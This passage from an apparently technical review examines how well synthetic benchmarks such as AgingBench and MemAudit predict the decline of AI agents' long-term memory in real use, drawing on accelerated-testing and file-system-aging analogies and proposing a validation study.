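AgingBench packs 200 sessions' worth of competing material into its 50-session histories. For each of the 12 facts, the user makes 12 competing statements about other people's brands, numbers and clinics. That adds up to 144 statements, or almost three per session. Few people tell an assistant the library membership numbers of a dozen relatives and friends. The measured interference after 50 sessions is therefore probably too high for most personal assistants, though it may be about right for a project manager's assistant that covers dozens of similar projects.

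Zhu and colleagues can answer that the density of similar entries is adjustable. An operator could count the similar entries in its own users' memories and look up the expected accuracy at that density. This already works for values that change, since the published results cover 6 to 30 versions. An operator whose users change their budget twice a year has little reason to worry about that failure in the first few years. But the published experiments don't vary the number of rival entries per fact, which is the setting most likely to be exaggerated in generated histories.

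### A user who never reacts

The scripted user states a fact once and never notices that the agent has lost it. A real user who gets a 900-euro meal plan will probably complain and repeat the figure, which gives the memory system another chance to save it. Some users in the diary trial repeated earlier information. A loss that is permanent in AgingBench may therefore last only until the next complaint in real use. Corrections can also make the right figure harder to find, since each one adds another message about budgets to the search.

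The reply to this objection is that the design deliberately leaves out the user's reminders, such as repeating a budget the assistant has forgotten. If an assistant works only because its user keeps reminding it, its memory is failing, and a test that allowed reminders would hide this.

Replacing the script with a model that plays the user would introduce other errors. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from four countries on customer-service tasks. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made the agent look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) made a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators. The simulators made the tasks easier and gave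 uniformly positive feedback where people expressed dissatisfaction. Neither study tested memory over many sessions, but a simulated user who is always satisfied is unlikely to supply the missing corrections.

### Model-written text and recurring conversations

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote and checked their material with particular model families, which may favor some of the models they tested. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) gives an example of such a bias. When several models judged sets of generated therapy conversations, the winning set depended on the judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, preferred the conversations by Gemma, another Google model. AgingBench avoids bias from model judges by scoring answers with fixed rules, but a model might still find text from its own family easier to read. The results show no sign of a large effect. OpenAI models did the final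 quality checks, yet Claude Haiku 5.5 did slightly better than GPT-6 Luna when both read the full history. An advantage that stayed constant over the sessions would raise the whole aging curve without changing its slope.

*Convomem Benchmark* (2025) raises the related worry that, in earlier tests, a system may recognize the important passages by their style. The inserted passages in AgingBench are easy to spot. In one session, a user who is planning meals suddenly asks about an app called Fintrac, gets the reply "That's helpful to know" and goes back to meals. A model that writes notes might single out this exchange but miss the same fact if a real user mentioned it halfway through a long complaint. AgingBench may therefore underestimate how often a system fails to save a fact. Style gives less help in choosing the right answer, because the generator inserts competing facts in the same way.

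Histories in the same setting also reuse filler. AgingBench has enough base conversations in each setting for about 240 sessions, so any two 200-session histories must share at least 160 sessions' worth. The planted facts differ, but the histories are not fully independent, so the uncertainty intervals are too narrow. If results from the three histories in each setting have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, and the intervals should be about 18% wider. For plain search with GPT-4o-mini, the interval for the loss to interference would widen from 28–46 points to 26–48, and the decline would still be clear.

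### Questions and tasks that need the same fact

The objections about density and the silent user suggest that AgingBench makes memory look worse than it is, but the wording of its questions makes memory look better. A direct question such as "Who is my current nutritionist?" shows that the agent needs a fact from memory, and which one. Real users more often ask for something that depends on the fact without mentioning it, as with the June meal plan.

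Zhu and colleagues therefore rewrote many of the questions as tasks. The question about the nutritionist became a request for an email to "my current nutritionist" about changing a meal plan. The history and the correct answer stay the same. The reply counts as correct if it contains the nutritionist's name, but not if it leaves a placeholder such as "[name]". To make sure the wording was fair, they kept a task only if a model that received all the relevant messages included the right name.

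Accuracy was lower in task form across the memory systems and settings that Zhu and colleagues tested. The gap appeared in the earliest sessions, and in most systems it grew as the history got longer. They plot the comparison as curves, without a table of exact values. The reason for the gap differed between memory designs. An agent that searches its memory has to work out what to search for, and a vague query returns more competing entries. An agent with its whole memory in the prompt often still had the fact but overlooked it while writing the email.

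Most wrong replies looked like finished work but left a placeholder, omitted the name or used someone else's. Only a minority of wrong replies asked the user.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap somewhat. An email that opens with "Hi" and no name counts as a failure, although the user could send it as it is. Leaving the budget out of a meal plan would matter more.

Evidence from real conversations supports the same conclusion. Behnam and colleagues showed a model three retrieved messages, then had it judge whether a question or user message needed memory. The model scored 0.80 on questions the researchers had written and 0.55 on messages users had sent, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They attribute the difference to the researchers' questions sharing more words with their evidence. The gap between recall and use in the diary trial is consistent with this.

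A clean test can therefore understate failures as well as overstate them. Dense competition and a user who never repeats anything lower measured accuracy, while direct questions and conspicuous facts raise it. Nobody has measured these effects together, so we can't assume they cancel out, and we can't correct for them with a single factor.

### MemAudit's simulated users

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, also used synthetic users, so the researchers knew each user's characteristics in advance. Each of the 50 simulated users had 31 hidden characteristics, such as a preference for blunt feedback or a past event that still affected the user's decisions. The agent helped each user with 31 everyday tasks, each of which gave the user a chance to reveal one characteristic without naming it. A separate model rejected or rewrote tasks that gave the characteristic away. Afterwards, one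 model tried to reconstruct the characteristics from the agent's memory, and another scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

The agents completed more than 99.8% of the tasks with or without a memory, so an operator who counted completed tasks would have seen no difference between the two. On reconstruction, three systems scored only 0.61 to 0.62 when the model could read the entire memory store, and 0.47 to 0.54 when it got only the top five search results.

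Ma and colleagues note that all the profiles are of people in the United States and that the results may not hold for multilingual users, very private users or users whose situation changes quickly. They also note that the tasks are ordinary, so the test provides little evidence about difficult or specialized work. Because the generator picked characteristics on which the user had a distinct position, they regard their absolute scores as upper bounds. They recommend the test for controlled comparisons of memory systems. The test examines each memory once, after the last task, so it cannot show a decline.

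An improvising user also brings back some uncertainty about what the agent was told. People checked 30 cases that a model had classified as memory failures and confirmed in 22 that the user had revealed the information. In the other eight, the agent may have had nothing to remember. AgingBench's fixed script rules out this problem but makes the conversation less natural.

### Do rankings agree on real and generated conversations?

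If memory systems ranked in the same order on a generated test as on real conversations, the test's other differences from real use would matter less. There is little evidence on whether they do.

Sumida and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They compared their memory conditions on three existing tests, one using LoCoMo's generated conversations and two using real ones. One of the real sets, *REALTALK* (2025), contains 21 days of messages between people and was built for comparison with simulated dialogue. The full history scored highest and the summary alone lowest, both on average across the three sets and on direct questions about the diary trial. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the average mixes real and generated text, and almost any test of recall should produce the same ranking because the conditions differ mainly in how much of the history the model can see.

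Sumida and colleagues tested memory at the same 72 moments with direct questions and by scoring ordinary replies, and the two tests ranked the systems in reverse order. On direct questions, the full history scored 79%, the memory agent Letta 61% and Mem0 42%. In ordinary replies, the full history led to 22% showing memory of the topic, compared with 57% for Letta and 58% for Mem0. Both tests used real text, so the reversal came from how they tested memory.

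Behnam and colleagues found another reversal within real data when they compared two simple ways of finding an earlier message that a reply needs: taking the last five messages, and searching for the five with the most similar words. Over all messages with a known reference, the last five included a needed message in 96% of cases and the word search did in 24%. For references outside the current conversation thread, the figures were 2% and 25%. Taking recent messages works better on average in everyday use because most messages refer to something the user has just said, but a generated test with questions only about the distant past will favor the word search.

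Generated tests also give conflicting results. *CloneMem* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses generated diaries, posts and messages covering one to three years of ten people's lives. The table compares its results for GPT-4o-mini with those of Ma and colleagues. Higher scores are better, but the two tests use different measures, so only the order within a row is meaningful.

| Test | Plain search | A-Mem | Mem0 |
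|---|---|---|---|
| MemAudit, entire store | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.613 |
| MemAudit, top five results | 0.503 | 0.540 | 0.473 |
| CloneMem, share of evidence in the top ten results | 0.275 | 0.269 | 0.175 |

The gaps in the first row are small enough to be noise. With limited search results, A-Mem beats plain search in MemAudit, but plain search is slightly ahead in CloneMem. Its lead in CloneMem is clear with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Mem0 comes last in both. In AgingBench with GPT-4o-mini, however, Mem0 lost the fewest points to interference and A-Mem lost the most of the three.

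*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports emotional support scores for models without a memory system, both in generated scenarios and in 30 conversations that replayed real people's messages. All three models tested both ways scored lower with the real messages, by 0.94 points on average, and their rankings on the two tests agreed moderately. This agreement is weak evidence because a rank correlation across three models can take only four values. People had also written the real messages in reply to another person, not to the model.

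These comparisons suggest that rankings depend at least as much on what a test asks as on whether its text is real.

### Three uses of a controlled result

Generated histories need the least fidelity when they are used to locate a fault. If an agent answers "StarlingBank" because its search missed the messages that showed whose app was whose, the developer has found a real defect, even if few users would trigger it. The test must run the same software and model as the deployed agent, under conditions that could plausibly occur, but it doesn't need to match how often they occur.

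Comparing systems also requires a rough idea of the mix of requests in real use, because different systems fail at different things. Suppose system A fails on 5% of requests about unchanged facts and 50% of requests about changed ones, while system B fails on 25% and 10%. A fails less often overall only if fewer than a third of the requests concern changed facts, so the developer just needs to know whether the real share is above or below one third. How an agent uses its memory can also matter. *MemArena* (2026), another synthetic test, lists comparing memory configurations as a valid use, but not ranking them without considering how each presents its memories to the model.

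Forecasting failures in the field requires the most. If each memory-dependent session involves one kind of pressure, the expected share of sessions that fail is

$$F = s \sum_k w_k \, f_k(d_k).$$

Here $s$ is the share of sessions that depend on memory, $w_k$ is the share of those sessions that involve pressure $k$, and $f_k(d_k)$ is the failure rate when that pressure has strength $d_k$. A controlled test can estimate $f_k$, but $s$, $w_k$ and $d_k$ have to come from real use.

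If a fifth of memory-dependent requests concern changed facts, system A fails on 14% of all memory-dependent requests and system B on 22%. If 3.5% of sessions depend on memory, as explicit cues in the diary trial suggest, memory failures affect about 0.5% of all sessions with A and 0.8% with B. If the share is 7.9%, these figures more than double, to 1.1% and 1.7%, but A still fails less often than B.

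Developers can add some of the missing information to a generated test. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) describes a benchmark whose designers extracted personas and interaction patterns from a month of real use and generated new dialogues from them, so the generator never saw the raw logs. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) goes further and bases its questions on participants' own long-term records. Both approaches make the content more realistic, but a forecast also depends on how people phrase their requests and what they do after a failure. If ordinary requests failed twice as often as direct questions, system A's 0.5% failure rate would become 1%. If users then noticed and repaired half of those failures, the rate of unrepaired failures would be 0.5%.

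## How could the same effects be verified at real timescales?

Forecasting failures in the field also requires knowing how quickly real use puts pressure on an agent's memory. AgingBench feeds a prepared history to the memory system as fast as the software can process it, while a user takes months to produce the same number of sessions. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the mechanisms they measured also compound over weeks of real deployment.

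### How long 50 sessions take

In the diary trial, Sumida and colleagues recorded an average of 46.8 sessions per user in about four months. At that pace, a user would reach 50 sessions in a little over four months and 200 sessions in about 17 months. The pace was partly artificial, because participants had agreed to write for at least an hour a month.

Few agents keep the same model for 17 months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by mid-April Claude Code was also running Opus 4.7. AgingBench replaces the model only in its maintenance test, and only once, at session 30, which a diary user would reach in the third month. A real memory store would probably be used with several models before session 200, so its aging curve would combine the effects of maintenance with those of the other three mechanisms.

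Heavy users of coding agents accumulate sessions much faster. Ben Vanik's Claude Code logs held 6,852 session files from about two months, or roughly 110 a day, a rate that would produce 200 sessions in less than two days. But Vanik ran many sessions in parallel across ten projects, and a session file is not necessarily a complete work episode, so most developers are surely far slower.

Sessions also differ in length. An AgingBench session has about 1,800 words from both sides combined. Diary users wrote around 200 words per session and got short replies, so a session had perhaps 350 words in total. By word count, 50 AgingBench sessions correspond to about 260 diary sessions, or nearly two years of diary use.

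No single measure of time suits all four mechanisms. Compression depends on how much text the agent has rewritten, interference on how many similar entries it has stored, revision on how often the user's life changes, and maintenance on the provider's schedule. Some memory systems also act on the date, for example by running a weekly cleanup. AgingBench's sessions have dates, but the software keeps the current date in Mem0's prompts fixed so that it can reuse cached model responses. A run may therefore miss any effect of passing time on what Mem0 writes.

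### When an accelerated test transfers

Engineers often have to predict in weeks how a part will wear over years. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median life falls to about 10 months. In the simplest model,

$$t_{\text{test}} = \frac{t_{\text{use}}}{AF}$$

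where $AF$ is the acceleration factor, here 112/8 = 14. The calculation assumes that running the machine more often does not change how many loads the bearing survives. If it overheated because it never had time to cool, it would fail sooner, and the test would underestimate its life at home. A guide from the standards organization ASTM calls a similar assumption crucial: the mechanism that causes failure under the higher stress must also be the one that limits life in normal use.

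An accelerated result applies at real timescales if the added stress speeds up the same failure without creating a new one, and if the acceleration factor is known. AgingBench's 50-session histories contain as much competing material as 200 sessions, but they don't speed up everything equally.

| Pressure on memory | In 50 sessions | In 200 sessions | Speed-up per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing statements about each fact | 12 | 12 | 4 times |
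| Versions of each changing value | 24 | 40 | 2.4 times |
| Total text, in tokens | 122,000 | 444,000 | 1.1 times |

At the diary's pace, a 50-session run therefore combines 17 months' worth of competing statements with four months' worth of rewriting, so no single factor converts its results into calendar time.

For plain search, the published figures allow a rough check on whether acceleration changes the failure. If errors about a changing value depend only on its number of versions, spreading those versions over more sessions should not change accuracy. With GPT-6 Luna, 54% of answers about values with 24 versions were outdated after 50 sessions, so at most 46% were correct. In the 200-session histories, accuracy was 53% with 20 versions and 32% with 30, which suggests about 45% with 24. The figures match well, but the 50-session figure comes from only 18 histories and has an uncertainty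 of about ±17 points.

Running summaries are a harder case because the acceleration meant to test interference could also cause compression. AgingBench limits a summary to 2% of the words in the history it covers, up to 4,000 words. After 50 sessions that allows about 1,800 words, and the prompt includes an instruction to keep every named person, place and product. After 200 sessions the summary has more than twice the room for the same number of competing statements but four times as many ordinary conversations to cover, so the net effect is unclear. AgingBench's generator can hold the density of competing material constant at any length, so researchers could run both versions and compare them.

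Escobar and Meeker distinguish tests that predict a product's life from tests that overload it to expose weaknesses. They consider it very risky to predict performance in normal use from an overload test, and cite a case in which engineers spent heavily to remove a failure that would never have occurred in actual use. Without measured acceleration factors, AgingBench's 50-session runs belong with the overload tests.

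### How well artificial aging matched a real disk

Computer scientists had a similar problem with file systems, the software that decides where on a disk each file goes. As people create and delete files, the free space breaks up, and new files are stored in scattered pieces that take longer to read. But researchers tended to test new designs on empty disks. In *File System Aging*, Smith and Seltzer (1997) aged a disk artificially and compared it with one aged by real use.

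They had nightly snapshots of a disk with graduate students' home directories, starting on the day the disk was set up. They compared successive snapshots to work out which files had appeared, changed or disappeared. They then replayed about 1.3 million operations on an empty disk, covering 215 days of use in 39 hours. The faster replay did not distort the results because this file system's behavior depends on the order of requests, not on the time between them.

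The layout score used to compare the disks is the share of blocks that directly follow the previous block of the same file. At the end, it was 0.815 on the real disk and 0.876 on the artificially aged one, so 18.5% and 12.4% of blocks were out of place, respectively. The replay therefore reproduced about two thirds of the fragmentation. The scores stayed close for the first half of the period, but the real disk then went through several large changes that the replay did not reproduce.

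Smith and Seltzer attribute the mismatch mainly to gaps in their records. Nightly snapshots miss files created and deleted on the same day, so they added such files from a week of activity on another server. They also assigned random times to deletions, although real deletions depend on what else is happening. Weekly copies of an agent's memory would likewise miss a note that the agent wrote on Monday and deleted on Tuesday.

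The replay was still useful for comparing designs. Two ways of allocating space performed almost equally on an empty disk, but one was up to 50% faster after artificial aging. A test can therefore give the wrong size for a decline and still reveal a real difference between systems. These results come from only one disk, though, and agent memory adds a complication because a language model may write different notes from the same conversation.

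In *File Systems Fated for Senescence?*, Conway, Bakshi and colleagues (2017) applied 10,000 successive updates from the Linux source code to several file systems. After every 100 updates, they timed a search through all the files, copied the files to a freshly formatted partition, and timed the search again. The fresh copy is a useful control because it has the same contents, so the difference in search time isolates aging. On ext4, a common Linux file system, aging more than doubled the search time after 100 updates. The comparison shows how much the test disk aged, but not whether a developer's own disk would age at the same rate.

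Researchers could run a similar control on an agent's memory by writing the facts that are still true into an empty store, then asking the agent the same questions with each store. A gap in performance would show how much the old store's history had hurt the agent's answers, apart from the difficulty of the questions.

### What deployments in 2026 have shown

Field evidence on agents with long-lived memory is still scarce. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) documents a coding agent that worked on one codebase for months. The agent's memory failures include repeated work, where it proposes something the project already has. This supports the view that memory fails in real use, but comparing the failure rate with AgingBench's would require counting how many times memory could have failed.

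*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examines whether agents become less safe as they accumulate ordinary, harmless memories. It tests seven memory designs over five streams of tasks. Like AgingBench, it notes that long deployments are hard to study because "many factors change simultaneously".

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, inspected the memory of Lita, a companion agent that nine colleagues used on Slack for about a month. Lita stored facts about each user, observations about their habits, and notes about how it was changing itself. The software was supposed to merge repeated observations and notes and raise their confidence ratings, but it never did. It detected repetition by splitting entries at spaces and looking for at least three shared words. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so each entry counted as one long word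 and no two could match.

The fault was discovered about four months after the deployment. Users had rated Lita's memory of past conversations at 67% of the scale and its understanding of their interests at 50%. The first rating was reasonable, since all 253 stored facts had survived, but the software had discarded 74% of its observations about users' habits.

Heavier use went with greater losses. The most talkative user's store kept 12 of 61 observations, and the least talkative user's kept 10 of 15. Part of this difference arose because the store could hold only 12 observations per user. An analyst who saw only the growing losses might attribute them to aging, although the merging step had been broken since the first day. A generated history in English would not have revealed the fault.

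To find out what a working merge step would have done, Ikeda and Ishikawa replayed all 184 notes that Lita had written about itself. A model merged each new note that it judged to add nothing to the earlier ones, and 47 notes (25.5%) merged. Under a narrower rule, which merged only notes that recorded the same specific realization, one note merged. Two people who applied the broader rule to a sample of pairs agreed little more than chance would predict. Adjusting the result to match human judgments raised the estimated share of merged notes to between 37.5% and 63%, depending on whose judgments the researchers used.

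The replay also kept Lita's notes fixed. If merging had worked, later prompts would have contained different notes, which would have changed the notes Lita wrote next. Ikeda and Ishikawa therefore treat the replay as a diagnosis of the merge rule, not a simulation of the repaired agent.

### A study that could check the curves

None of these deployments compares a real user's memory with a generated one over the same number of sessions. The study proposed below would do so by combining methods from the work above, but nobody appears to have carried it out.

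1. Recruit users who start with an empty memory and agree to let researchers copy it. Save the whole store every ten sessions and after session 8, and log every write, deletion, software update and change of model.
2. For each user, choose about 20 facts stated in the first eight sessions, such as a grocery budget or a nutritionist's name. At the end, ask the user which are still true and when the others changed.
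3. After the last session, have one fixed model answer the same questions from every saved copy, without changing the copies. This gives the live curve.
4. Feed the same conversations to an empty copy of the memory system, keeping its software and writing model fixed. Ask the questions at the same points to get the replayed curve. Do this twice to see how much identical runs differ.
5. Generate several histories to match each user's number of sessions, amount of text, competing statements and changes of value. Their average gives the generated curve.

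The third step should use a model whose weights the researchers can store, because a provider may withdraw a hosted model before the study ends.

Let $F$ be the fall in accuracy between session 8 and the last session. The gap between the live and generated results then has two parts:

$$F_{\text{live}} - F_{\text{gen}} = (F_{\text{live}} - F_{\text{replay}}) + (F_{\text{replay}} - F_{\text{gen}})$$

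The difference between the live and replay results reflects what happened to the live system, such as updates, new models and faults. The difference between the replay and generated results reflects how real conversations differ from generated ones. If accuracy falls by 30 points live, 22 in the replay and 20 in the generated histories, the live system's changes account for 8 points of the 10-point gap between the live and generated results, and the conversations account for 2.

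Replays could also test whether the mechanisms make each other worse. Suppose replacing the model lowers accuracy by 5 points on its own and competing statements lower it by 20. If the two together lower it by 35, the extra 10 points come from their interaction. Researchers could measure this by replaying a real history with neither factor, with each one alone, and with both.

Researchers could start a smaller version now by replaying the diary conversations that Sumida and colleagues released and generating matching histories. This would test whether real conversations affect an agent's memory over time in the same way as generated ones, but not how live updates affect it.

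### What would confirm or refute the controlled findings

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| All three curves fall by similar amounts | Confirms the controlled finding for this memory system and these users |
| Replayed and generated curves fall alike, but the live curve falls less | Confirms the effect under a fixed model but weakens it as a forecast, because changes to the live system offset it |
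| Replayed and generated curves fall alike, but the live curve falls more | Confirms the effect but shows that live operation causes further losses |
| The replayed curve falls much less than the generated one | Weakens the estimated size of the effect, though systems may still rank in the same order |
| The generated curve falls and the replayed curve stays flat | Refutes the claim that the generator reproduces the process at these pressures |

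Researchers would have to decide in advance how close counts as similar. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 58%, as with plain search in AgingBench. With 20 facts per user, chance alone gives each user's fall a standard deviation of about 12 points. If users also truly differ by about 15 points, the combined figure is 19. With 16 users and eight generated histories for each, the 95% interval for the difference between the replayed and generated falls would extend about 10 points either way:

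$$1.96 \times 0.19 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{128}} \approx 0.10$$

If the two drops were truly equal, a study of this size could usually show that they differ by less than 20 points. Lowering that limit to 10 points would take about 64 users. The study would not measure how often forgetting spoils ordinary sessions; an operator would still need a memory hold-out for that.

### What the study would cost

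The largest drawback is the risk to privacy. The saved copies could contain users' health and financial details, and information about relatives who never agreed to take part. As in a memory hold-out, when a user deletes something, operators would have to delete it from every copy. Operators could reduce the risk by running the questions on their own machines and giving researchers only the scores.

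Full anonymity would also limit what researchers could learn from the study. Ikeda and Ishikawa's questionnaire was anonymous, so they couldn't tell whether the users whose observations the software discarded most often were the least satisfied. A coded identifier would allow that comparison but protect participants less.

Real histories also come without a record of the correct answers. Asking users for those answers during the study might prompt them to repeat the facts to the agent, which would refresh its memory. Asking only at the end avoids this, but users may not remember when something changed. Researchers would therefore have to check the users' answers against the transcripts and drop any facts on which the two conflict.

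Some users would leave before the end, perhaps because their agent kept forgetting things. The copies saved before they left would still be useful, and researchers could check whether these users' curves had already fallen further than those of other users. If a third of participants left, the study would need to start with 24 to finish with 16. At the diary's pace, 200 sessions would take so long that the memory system might be obsolete by the time the results came out.

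Coding agents may therefore be the most practical place to start. A developer who opens four sessions a day reaches 200 in 50 days. The project's version history also provides some of the correct answers for grading, because it records which build command or software version was correct on each date.
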